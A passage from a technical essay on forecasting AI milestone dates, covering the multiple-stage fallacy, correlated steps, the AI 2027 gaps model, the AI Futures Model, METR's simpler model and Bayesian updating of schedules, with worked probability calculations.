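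Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to try their own numbers. Readers can account for correlation between steps by adjusting the later, conditional probabilities. For example, someone who thinks that cheap computing and large-scale chip production tend to arrive together should raise the 46% for chip production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that a total above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities, since a typical step would need a probability of 79%.

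Later evidence is most relevant to the software steps. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is a reason to raise the 60% for algorithms. But even if both software steps were certain, and nothing else changed, the total would be only 1.7%. Estimates that training efficiency improves by a factor of two to five each year are less direct evidence about running costs, since cheaper training doesn't always mean cheaper use. If the running-cost step were also certain, the total would be 10%.

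The rapid growth of computing power since 2023 makes the step on chips and power more likely, although OpenAI projects that this growth will slow after about 2028. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is relevant to the derailment steps, but six weeks is very little when the deadline is 2043. The joint probability of avoiding all five derailments is 38%. If the risk is the same every year, reaching December 2026 without a derailment raises that to about 45%, and the probability of completing every step to about 0.5%.

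These adjustments treat the steps one at a time. Faster AI research might also make chips cheaper and robots better. If so, the same evidence should raise several of the conditional probabilities at once.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for a group of errors that make the product of many probabilities too small. The standard example is Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each of six stages and arrived at 2%, but Trump won (van Gelder 2016, *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*). A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. If the stages have a correlation of 0.6, the chance of passing all six is 18%.

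*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's list of errors people make when multiplying the probabilities of stages. Besides using unconditional probabilities, people overlook other ways of reaching a stage, so not every listed stage has to happen. They also favor probabilities near the middle of the scale, which lets a motivated skeptic push the total toward zero by adding stages. For example, if ten steps should each be given 95%, their joint probability is 60%, but a forecaster who cautiously gives each one 85% gets 20%.

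People who know the rule can still make the first error. According to Yudkowsky, people who imagine that the early stages succeeded change their minds less than they would if they saw them succeed. Kaufman agrees that this is a weakness of the method.

A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an online post of the AGI forecast, objected that probabilities can be multiplied only if they are independent, and that the steps on running costs and chip production are strongly correlated. The general claim is wrong, because probabilities of dependent steps can be multiplied if each is conditional on the steps before it. The objection holds only if the 46% for chips and power is actually unconditional. In that case, a correlation of 0.6 with running costs would raise it to 83%, and the overall probability to 0.7%.

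Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their probabilities are already conditional. They assume that a world on course for transformative AGI builds chip factories and power plants much faster than today, and say their unconditional probability for this would be substantially lower. They also assume that such a world has a higher risk of war and restrictive regulation. Progress toward AGI is then negatively correlated with avoiding these disruptions, so using unconditional probabilities for them would make the overall probability too high.

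The estimates may still not fully account for the earlier steps. Much of the risk from war concerns Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But the step on avoiding war assumes that chip production has already grown massively, probably in more places, so that risk may be lower. Raising the probability of that step from 70% to 85% would bring the probability of completing every step to 0.5%.

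Suppose the probabilities of the five technical steps were all unconditional, and every pair of steps had a correlation of 0.6. The chance of completing all five would then be about 10% instead of 1.1%, and the forecast would be 3.8% instead of 0.4%. Even perfect correlation among the five could raise the forecast only to 6%, because the step on running costs has a 16% chance and the derailment steps together have a 38% chance. A failure to condition could therefore make the forecast too low by a factor of about ten, but anyone who believes that transformative AGI is likely by 2043 must also reject some of the individual probabilities, above all the 16%.

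### Unnecessary steps and alternative routes

If a step might turn out to be unnecessary, its factor in the product should be

1 − n + n × s

where n is the chance that it is needed and s is the chance that it succeeds if needed. Suppose robots and faster learning each have a 50% chance of being unnecessary, independently of each other. Their factors rise from 60% and 40% to 80% and 70%, and the total rises to 0.9%.

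Whether a step is needed also depends on the milestone. Robots belong on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list because their milestone covers nearly all valuable tasks, including physical work, but they wouldn't belong on a list for automating office work. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplies the probabilities of six premises to get about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith points out that such a figure is a lower bound, since a catastrophe might not require every premise.

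Steps can also overlap. In the forum discussion of the AGI forecast, another commenter asked what the 60% for algorithms covers, since later factors allow for the algorithms not working in a realistic amount of time. If the 60% already included fast enough learning, the separate 40% for learning speed would count the same obstacle twice, and removing it would raise the total to 1%.

An omitted route can matter more than any of this when the product is small. If p is the chance that the listed route succeeds and r is the chance that another route succeeds when the first fails,

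P(milestone) = p + (1 − p) × r

If p is 0.4%, an overlooked route with only a 5% chance raises the total to 5.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this problem by making their steps generic, so that any algorithm or type of AI would count. They do assume that transformative AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips from expensive factories, which seems a safe assumption.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that counting the routes to an event can overstate its probability. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, but if the routes have a correlation of 0.6, the chance is 36%. A forecaster who wants a particular answer can raise the estimate by listing more routes or lower it by listing more required steps.

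### What short lists leave out

The main reply to the multiple-stage fallacy is that the steps exist whether or not the forecaster lists them. A forecaster who guesses the overall probability directly can ignore most of them. Van Gelder describes one common such error, failing to multiply the probabilities in a chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that the product of their own estimates was much lower than they had intuitively expected. Kaufman argues that working through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take.

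Suppose a milestone has ten requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met by the deadline. A forecaster who thinks only about a typical requirement might give the whole milestone a 90% chance. The true chance is 35% if the requirements are independent, and 64% if shared inputs give them a correlation of 0.6. The forecaster's guess is therefore 55 points too high in the first case and 26 in the second. Multiplying the ten unconditional probabilities gives 35%, which is 29 points too low when the requirements are correlated.

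A short list of steps need not make the forecast too optimistic, because one step can cover several requirements. For example, "Running costs fall below $25 per hour" covers better chips, cheaper power and more efficient software. The overall probability is inflated only if the forecaster forgets some of these when choosing the step's probability. Forecasters can check their estimate for a broad step by splitting it into parts and multiplying the parts' conditional probabilities. If the product differs from the original estimate, the forecaster either overlooked something in that estimate or did not properly condition the parts' probabilities on one another.

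There is little evidence on which error is more common in forecasts of this kind. Kaufman's best example of success is the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates its overall purchase rate by multiplying the shares of customers who go from each stage to the next. These estimates do fairly well, and in Kaufman's view much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can observe the conditional rates directly, because thousands of customers reach each stage. AGI forecasters have no comparable data for estimating, for example, the probability that enough chips are built once AGI algorithms have been invented.

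Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that each probability in the estimate was conditional. For example, Kaufman gave little weight to the cost of simulating a brain because a society able to scan one would probably have very cheap computers. But Kaufman also admitted that the first version had so many categories for "other" failures that their combined chance was 75%.

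### Connecting many claims in one network

A single product of probabilities cannot represent alternative routes or an input that affects several steps. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is the summary report of a project that tried to include both. It describes a map of the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI, from general beliefs about intelligence, through the routes to high-level machine intelligence, to the ways humans might lose control. High-level machine intelligence means machines able to do almost all economically relevant information-processing work.

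The map's arrows work like those in a belief network, and the part that forecasts dates also resembles a dependency network. Each route, such as current deep learning or brain simulation, needs both hardware and software, so it is ready when the later of the two arrives. The milestone arrives when the first route is ready. The model then takes a weighted combination of this date and estimates from other methods, such as extrapolating past progress.

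The routes all use the same estimate of the compute available each year, which one module calculates by dividing the budget of a large AI project by the price of compute. If chips stop improving early in a simulation run, the hardware for every route therefore arrives late.

The MTAIR team identified two opposite biases in this structure. If the estimates contain independent errors, the date for the route that looks earliest is likely to be too early, and the date for the later requirement within each route is likely to be too late. The team corrected neither bias because it didn't know which was larger. The model also cannot contain loops, so it handles feedback poorly, including the effect of early AI systems on the economy that pays for later ones.

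The team planned to get the numbers from experts, but first wanted to find out whether experts meant the same things by the same words. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes a pile sort, a method from anthropology in which each expert groups cards bearing terms from AI safety, adds any that are missing, and explains the choices. Asking when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is of little use if respondents define it differently or reject the concept.

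Experts would give probabilities later, along with how confident they were in them. The team also planned to let their answers change the map's structure. An expert might say that hardware will improve faster if early AI speeds up economic growth, which would justify adding an arrow as well as using two different growth rates. Other entries would represent doubts about the whole exercise, such as whether long-term forecasts or the model itself were reliable. Monte Carlo simulation would then be used to calculate the probabilities of the outcomes from the inputs.

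The team completed the qualitative map and an initial software version that can accept probabilities. When it published the plan, it had tried the pile sort internally but not with outside experts. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 master's thesis, reports that the software demonstration included Carlsmith's argument. The thesis estimates that turning one such argument into a formal model took 200 to 400 hours of expert work, and that updating a model meant rebuilding most of it. It proposes using language models to speed up this work. That would help draw the map, but someone would still have to supply the conditional probabilities, which are also the hardest part of a ten-step product.

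## Published simulations of AI milestone dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes two simulations behind the scenario's dates. The simpler one extends the trend in time horizons. Lifland gives more weight to the other, benchmarks and gaps, a dependency network that forms a single chain.

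### A chain of capability gaps

The first milestone in the chain is matching the best humans' score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The last is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has research engineers, using 5% of its compute. Seven gaps separate the two milestones. Each milestone after the first keeps the requirements of the one before and adds another, so they have to arrive in order. The network therefore has no merge points, and the time from the first milestone to the last is the sum of the gaps.

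The model measures gaps in months of progress at the pace of 2024. It calculates the time-horizon gap, which ends with AI that can do month-long coding tasks, from the required task length and the time each doubling takes. Lifland's median for this gap is 18 months. The other six gaps have lognormal distributions, and Lifland gave an 80% range for each. The means in the table follow from those ranges.

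| Gap | What the AI has to handle | 80% range (months) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of 500,000 lines or more | 0.5 to 18 | 3 | 8.0 |
| Feedback loops | Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 0.8 to 45 | 6 | 20.7 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that interact | 0.5 to 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Specialization | The actual projects of AI companies | 0.5 to 6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
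| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents, 30 times as fast | 1 to 48 | 6.9 | 21.7 |
| Other | Anything not on the list | 1 to 30 | 5.5 | 13.2 |

The last gap allows for steps missing from the list, though its size can only be a guess, as are the sizes of most of the other gaps. For the feedback loops gap, Lifland estimated that removing RE-Bench's automatic scoring would add 1 to 18 months. Lifland multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real projects are much harder to score, and then by 10 to 50%, because AI that had crossed the earlier gaps would have solved part of the problem.

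AI shortens the gaps in calendar time by speeding up research. Lifland expected that when AI matched the best humans on RE-Bench, algorithmic progress would be about 17% faster than in 2024, and that once superhuman coders existed, it would be 8.5 times as fast. The model raises the rate exponentially between these points and averages it with the rate of compute growth, which AI does not speed up. The medians of all seven gaps add up to about 43 months of progress, which takes about 22 calendar months at these rates. Lifland's 80% range for the final multiplier runs from 2.5, at which the same progress takes 32 months, to 40, at which it takes 14.

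The times taken to cross the gaps are dependent in two ways. The same speed-up multiplier affects the pace at which every gap in a run is crossed. Lifland and Jurkovic also draw the gap sizes with a positive correlation, because they think the difficulties of the various capabilities are probably related. They use a Gaussian copula with a coefficient of 0.7, according to a footnote. Because the gap sizes are so skewed, the ordinary correlation is much lower, only 0.44 between the two largest gaps.

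In the original version, Lifland's median arrival date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, with an 80% range from December 2025 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027. After both adjusted for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics, Lifland arrived at 2030 and Jurkovic at 2028. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, mainly to allow for diminishing returns to research, and its median moved to March 2030.

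### What correlation does to the sum of the gaps

The six lognormal gaps show how much the coefficient matters. This calculation leaves out the time-horizon gap and the speed-ups, so the results are in months of progress at the 2024 pace rather than calendar time.

For a lognormal quantity, an 80% range covers 2.56 standard deviations of the logarithm. The range for engineering complexity is 0.5 to 18 months, so

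standard deviation of the logarithm = ln(18/0.5) / 2.56 = 1.40

mean = 3 × exp(1.40²/2) = 8.0 months

The mean is more than twice the median because a few very long delays pull it up. The six means add up to about 68 months, whatever the correlation. The variances and covariances determine the standard deviation of the total, and Fenton–Wilkinson matching then gives a median.

| Correlation of log sizes | Mean total | Standard deviation | Fitted median |
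|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 100 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 127 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 68 | 146 | 29 |

Correlation therefore makes the median earlier without changing the mean. At least one of the six gaps exceeds its own 90th percentile in 47% of runs when the gaps are independent, but in only 26% when their correlation is 0.7. With correlation, the long delays fall together in fewer runs, which become very long, and more of the remaining runs are short.

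The fit is crude because the gaps are so skewed that their sum is not close to lognormal. For independent gaps, it puts the median a few months too low. Perfectly correlated gaps need no fit because they all fall at the same percentile. The median total is then the sum of the six medians, about 25 months, and the 80% range is 4 to 151 months.

A forecaster who drew these gaps independently would put the median too late and underestimate the chance of a very early arrival. But the choice of forecaster matters more than the choice of correlation. Jurkovic's six medians add up to 17 months, and those of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch add up to 62. The FutureSearch medians are all above Lifland's, while Jurkovic's are all at or below them. Drawing one forecaster at random in each run would therefore increase the correlation between the gaps.

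### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and objected to the structure of both simulations as well as their numbers (*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, 2025).

The sharpest objection concerns the time horizon. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time for all later doublings together is limited:

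4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

Every time horizon, however long, arrives within 45 months, regardless of the starting point. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The original version also used exactly 10% in every run, so its ranges left out the uncertainty in one of its most influential numbers.

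This affects the gaps model less, because the curve there applies only until AI can do month-long tasks. titotal's main objection to that model is that the benchmark, RE-Bench, has no effect on the result. The curve that Lifland and Jurkovic fitted to RE-Bench scores reached the required level in 2026, but the simulation uses dates that each of them set by judgment. Lifland's 80% range was September 2025 to January 2031. The RE-Bench curve also depended on an assumed maximum score. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data, the fit implied that scores had already nearly stopped rising.

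Another objection, which titotal presents as an inconsistency, is about dependence. Lifland sized the engineering gap by assuming that time horizons would be doubling every 3 months when AI reached that point. But the simulation calculates this doubling time itself, and on the accelerating curve it would have fallen to about 1.2 months. The engineering gap should then be smaller in runs with fast doubling and larger in runs with slow doubling. A correlation between gap sizes doesn't create this link, because it doesn't use the doubling time in a given run. Calculating the gap from the doubling time within each run would fix this.

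titotal also ran the speed-up formula backward. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. The speed-ups matter a great deal to the forecast, since taking them out of Lifland's original gaps model moves the median four years later.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several of them. They accepted that the RE-Bench step could perhaps be dropped. But they defended using judgment where data are missing, arguing that leaving out an important influence is also an assumption. They also held that a superhuman coder by 2027 remained a serious possibility, and its probability in Lifland's revised models was still about 25 to 40%.

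Both sides have a point. titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit the time-horizon data, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. Eleven data points are too few to choose between them, so the dates depended more on judgment than the presentation suggested. But choosing a plain exponential is a judgment too, and titotal offered no alternative forecast. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project conceded most of the argument about speed-ups. It said its old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and had interpolated the speed-up incorrectly.

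### From gaps to equations

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the chain with the AI Futures Model, which calculates the state of AI research from one moment to the next. Milestones in such a model are levels that a simulation run reaches, so no one has to estimate the time between them directly.

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a model of this type in 2023. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, which it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute AI would need to do 20% of them and then all of them. In the model, software and hardware research both sped up as AI took over more tasks. With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040.

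Compute and algorithms then improved faster than those settings allowed. With updated inputs and the same equations, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier than before. A simulation covers that possibility only if its ranges for the growth rates are wide enough to include the rates that actually occur.

The AI Futures Model tracks several milestones, two of which matter most for its published dates. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher can replace the human researchers as well, so it needs research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results.

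The main inputs are paths for the company's compute and human workforce. At each step, the model goes through the following calculation:

1. Combine human programmers and AI into a total amount of coding labor.
2. Combine that labor with the compute available for experiments, and allow for research taste, to get research effort.
3. Convert research effort into better software, with each improvement harder to find than the last.
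4. Recalculate effective compute.
5. Use effective compute to update how much coding AI can do and how good its research taste is.

The original version calculated how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs by extending the trend in time horizons. It relates effective compute to the time horizon similarly to Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, but it also models AI labor feeding back into research.

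Most of the dependence comes from the shared inputs in the equations. The AI Futures Project also correlated the parameters for how quickly AI improves at coding with those for how quickly it improves at research taste. As a result, an early first milestone is a sign that the later ones will follow quickly. In 17% of all runs, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take less than 70% as long as the one before, even if only research taste improved. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%.

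Kokotajlo doubts this. If automation comes late, companies will have accumulated far more compute, and progress afterward could be extremely fast. The date of automation and the time from automation to superintelligence would then be negatively correlated. Both effects could operate at once, and the sign of the overall correlation would depend on whether uncertainty about research difficulty or about the arrival date matters more.

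The model has no separate equation for data. It assumes that progress in data is proportional to algorithmic progress, which is the same as giving the two a correlation of 1, so no run can have both excellent algorithms and a shortage of training data. With Lifland's settings, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032 outside the model, mainly because of possible data bottlenecks and unknown mistakes in the model. This adjustment delays the median, but it can't show which milestones a data shortage would delay most.

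The new model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive about five years later than the old time-horizon model did. Weaker speed-ups from AI before that point accounted for about two years of the difference. New parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of compute for experiments each accounted for about one year.

### The 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount.

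In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways to set the level an Automated Coder requires. One uses the revenue of AI companies. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They also published a version simple enough to work out by hand. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

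number of doublings = log₂(19) = 4.25

time = 4.25 × 5 = 21 months

This gives May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, which the three forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the wait falls to 15 months. If the uplift was already 4, as employees reported in April, the wait falls to 13 months even with the slower doubling. Estimates of the current uplift and of its growth both rely partly on these surveys, so their errors may be correlated, but the simple version does not model this correlation.

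The full forecasts for the Automated Coder agreed closely on the early dates and hardly at all on the late ones.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because all three methods use the same equations for compute, labor and software after the starting point, and the same person chose their parameters. An error in any of these shared parts would move all three dates together.

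The largest revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the assessment implied progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They concluded that their model had been wrong but could not establish why. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

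These dates come from several methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty in the parameters. Extending the speed-up that employees report gives mid-2028. The AI Futures Model gives a median of February 2027 across only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because that condition removes many runs in which AI was improving faster.

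The February date is less reliable than the number of runs behind the full model might suggest. It is based only on runs that match an event to which the model gave less than a 4% chance, and these runs rely on unusual combinations of parameters. The frequency of those combinations depends on the assumed correlations and on the tails of each distribution, for which there is the least evidence. The straight-line extrapolations avoid this problem but leave out any further acceleration.

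Other forecasters who looked at the same evidence were more cautious. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply.

### METR's eight-parameter model

In February 2026, METR published a two-equation model of AI research as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model. Kwa, who built it in about 15 hours, used eight parameters and counted 33 in the larger model. Kwa's main reason for simplifying was that the larger model was hard to understand and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. One parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028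 to 2049. Kwa argued that uplift would be a firmer basis for forecasts than time horizons, and the AI Futures Project made uplift its preferred basis in August.

The milestone in Kwa's model is AI that can do 99% of the work of AI research and development. The share AI can do never reaches 100%, which is one of several deliberately conservative choices. The model does not use time horizons or treat coding and research taste as separate skills, and people remain the bottleneck for work AI cannot yet do.

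The two most influential inputs are how quickly automation rises with effective compute and how fast software improvements get harder to find. The division of credit between labor and compute has little effect, because both are growing quickly. Kwa's range for the first input implies that effective compute has to grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to take automation from 50% to 73%. Going from 50% to 99% requires 4.6 times as much growth on a logarithmic scale. Kwa assumed that in early 2026 software efficiency was growing by a factor of 5 a year and compute by a factor of 2.6, so effective compute was growing by a factor of 13. If that rate held, going from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

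Kwa drew each parameter independently from its own triangular distribution, except the exponents for labor and compute. Kwa calculated those from their sum and labor's share of it, so they depend on each other. The median date for 99% automation was 2032. According to Kwa, dates after 2036 would require both that automation rise slowly with effective compute and that software improvements quickly get harder.

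The assumption of independence affects how likely these late dates are. Suppose a late date requires both inputs to fall in the least favorable fifth of their ranges. The chance of that is 4% if the inputs are independent and about 10% if their correlation is 0.6. They could well be correlated, since hard problems in AI research might both resist automation and slow the search for better software. It would therefore be better to judge the risk of a long delay by rerunning the model with these inputs correlated.

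Kwa's model uses the same growth paths for compute and staff in every run. Staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, while compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and then more slowly. Because these paths don't vary, they add nothing to the spread or correlation of the dates, and the model's range of dates is too narrow for anyone who is unsure how compute and staff will grow.

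Kwa wanted to check the smaller model against earlier years, but AI did so little research before 2025 that there was almost nothing to compare. Its eight guessed parameters are easier to examine than the larger model's 33, which is an advantage when neither set can be tested. The two models give similar dates, but this is not independent support, because Kwa based the smaller model on the larger one and took some of its parameter ranges from earlier forecasts.

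### What the models leave independent

| | Benchmarks and gaps | AI Futures Model | METR's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that link the milestones in a run | Speed-up from AI, slower growth in compute and staff from about 2028 | Compute, staff, software efficiency | Compute, staff, software efficiency |
| Correlations added by hand | 0.7 between gap sizes | Between the parameters for coding and research taste | None |
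| Important links left out | Between the RE-Bench date and the gaps | From AI's economic success to compute | Between most parameters, and from AI's economic success to compute |

In the gaps model, the documented correlation links the gaps to each other but not to the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench. If AI research is harder than expected, that date should be later and the gaps larger. Leaving out this connection makes the range of dates for the superhuman coder too narrow, for the same reason that treating the gaps as independent would.

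The two later models build the connection into their equations, but neither includes the effect of AI on the wider economy. A company whose AI can do most coding work would earn more and could buy more chips, which would bring the next milestone closer. If early AI disappointed customers, investors might cut spending, which would delay later milestones. Both effects should make the milestone dates more strongly correlated than they are in the models. Epoch AI's separate model, GATE, includes this feedback.

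All of these forecasts also leave out deliberate slowdowns. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no such slowdowns, no large catastrophe and no break in the chip supply. The AI Futures Project announced in August that its dates assume development as fast as technically feasible. Leaving out slowdowns makes the forecasts easier to interpret, but someone who wants the actual date of a milestone has to account for possible slowdowns.

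A risk driver can make milestone dates correlated. Suppose two dates would otherwise be independent, each with a standard deviation of 2 years, and there is a 30% chance of an international agreement that delays both by 5 years. This possibility makes both expected dates 1.5 years later. It also adds 0.3 × 0.7 × 5² = 5.25 to the variance of each date and to the covariance between them, so their correlation rises from zero to 5.25 / (4 + 5.25) = 0.57.

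## Revising the remaining dates as milestones arrive

Correlation also determines how much a forecaster learns about the other milestones when one arrives. If milestone A arrives two years early, it may have been easier than expected, or the compute, data and algorithms it shares with milestone B may be improving faster than expected. Only the second explanation is a reason to expect B sooner. If A and B are uncorrelated, the forecaster learns nothing about B's date from A's.

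### Updating on an arrival and on an absence

Suppose A and B are jointly normal with correlation r, and A arrives at time a. Then

mean(B given A) = mean(B) + r × (SD(B) / SD(A)) × (a − mean(A))

variance(B given A) = variance(B) × (1 − r²)

where SD is the standard deviation. In the example, A and B each have a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 2. If A arrives in year 3 and the correlation is 0.6, B's expected date moves to 5 + 0.6 × (3 − 5) = 3.8 years, and its standard deviation falls to 1.6. In the common-factor version, this credits 1.2 years of A's two-year lead to the shared inputs and 0.8 years to A alone.

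But it is now year 3 and B has not arrived, while this distribution gives a 31% chance that it already has. The second step removes the part before year 3 and rescales the rest. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, cut off at time t, the new mean is

m + s × φ(k) / (1 − Φ(k)), where k = (t − m) / s

Here k is −0.5, and B's expected date is 3.8 + 1.6 × 0.509 = 4.6 years. A forecaster who stopped after the first step would expect B at 3.8 years, almost ten months too early. With no correlation, the first step changes nothing and the second gives 5 + 2 × 0.288 = 5.6 years.

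The news also changes the forecast for C. If all three tasks have a correlation of 0.6, C's expected duration falls from 2 years to 1.55, and its expected finish moves from 7.7 years to 6.2. If the tasks are independent, the expected finish moves only from 8.1 years to 7.6.

A milestone's continued absence is also evidence. If B still hasn't arrived by year 6, its expected date is year 6.7, and C's expected duration is back up to 1.95 years because B's delay has offset almost all of the effect of A's early arrival.

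For lognormal durations, we can apply the first step to the logarithms. If the logarithms have a correlation of 0.6, B's expected date is 4.2 years, compared with 5.4 under independence. The range can now widen as well as narrow. Suppose B starts only when A finishes. If A takes 3 years, the standard deviation of B's duration falls from 2 years to 1.2, but if A takes 10 years, it rises to 2.4. The AI Futures Project similarly told a reader that another year of data should reduce the uncertainty in its own forecasts on average, but could increase it if progress looks slower.

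### Reweighting the runs of a simulation

The simplest way to update a simulation is to discard the runs that conflict with what has happened. In about 600 of 10,000 runs of the example, A arrives within three months of year 3. B arrives after year 3 in about 420 of those, and its average arrival date in them is its revised date. The same 420 runs give revised dates for C and everything after it, without a formula. But each further arrival removes most of the remaining runs, so after two or three there may be too few to use.

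Weighting wastes less. In each run, the computer draws the shared factor and calculates how probable an arrival in year 3 would be for A given that factor. This becomes the run's weight. It then draws the other tasks as usual and gives a weight of zero to any run in which B arrives before year 3. The forecaster can check how much information is left with

effective number of runs = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

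For the update on A alone, 10,000 weighted runs give about as much precision as 5,500 ordinary ones. The equivalent number falls sharply when the observed events were unlikely under the model, as happened when the AI Futures Project had to rely on runs matching an event with a probability below 4%.

### Updating construction schedules

A Bayesian network can do the same revision without discarding anything, because its software recalculates every quantity when someone enters an observation. Nduka and van Dorp built one with 91 nodes for their 18-task shipbuilding schedule. A common percentile sits at the top of the network and is initially equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A high value raises the most likely duration of every task, and each task's actual duration varies around that value. When one task finishes late, the software raises its estimate of the common percentile,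 which lengthens the expected durations of the unfinished tasks.

Two parameters set the strength of dependence for the whole network, replacing 153 separate correlations. They are chosen using answers to the exceedance question about tasks that directly follow one another. Nduka and van Dorp used 18 illustrative answers, which averaged 0.66, and searched for parameters that reproduced this average while keeping the tasks' variances close to those from a modified PERT formula.

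In their test, every task took its 95th-percentile duration, so the project finished after 173.4 days. The table shows the expected completion time in days at each stage, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Tasks finished | With dependence | Independent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152.6 (10.8) | 152.2 (4.5) |
| 1 | 163.3 (8.4) | 152.2 (4.5) |
| 4 | 170.3 (5.0) | 154.6 (4.3) |
| 6 (a third of the way through) | 171.2 (4.0) | 157.0 (3.9) |
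| 11 (two thirds of the way through) | 172.6 (2.1) | 164.8 (2.6) |

The first task was a piping layout that was unlikely to hold up the project. Its delay therefore left the expected completion time unchanged in the model that treated tasks as independent, but moved it by almost 11 days in the model that treated them as dependent. A third of the way through the project, the independent model's expected finish was still more than four of its own standard deviations before the actual finish.

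This test strongly favors the dependent model, since every task was late to the same degree. Nduka and van Dorp acknowledge that this may overstate the benefit. They did not test the opposite case, in which the first task is late for reasons that don't affect the others and the rest go normally. The dependent model would then have wrongly predicted further delays, and its expected date after the first task would have been about 11 days too late.

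Updating can help even without correlation. In *Bayesian Probabilistic Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins*, Khoshkonesh, Mohammadagha and colleagues (2026) start with a lognormal distribution for each task's duration. When a noisy measurement of a duration arrives, they revise that task's distribution and run 10,000 new simulations of the whole schedule. They tested this on standard networks of about 30, 60 and 120 tasks, using invented measurements and three levels of uncertainty.

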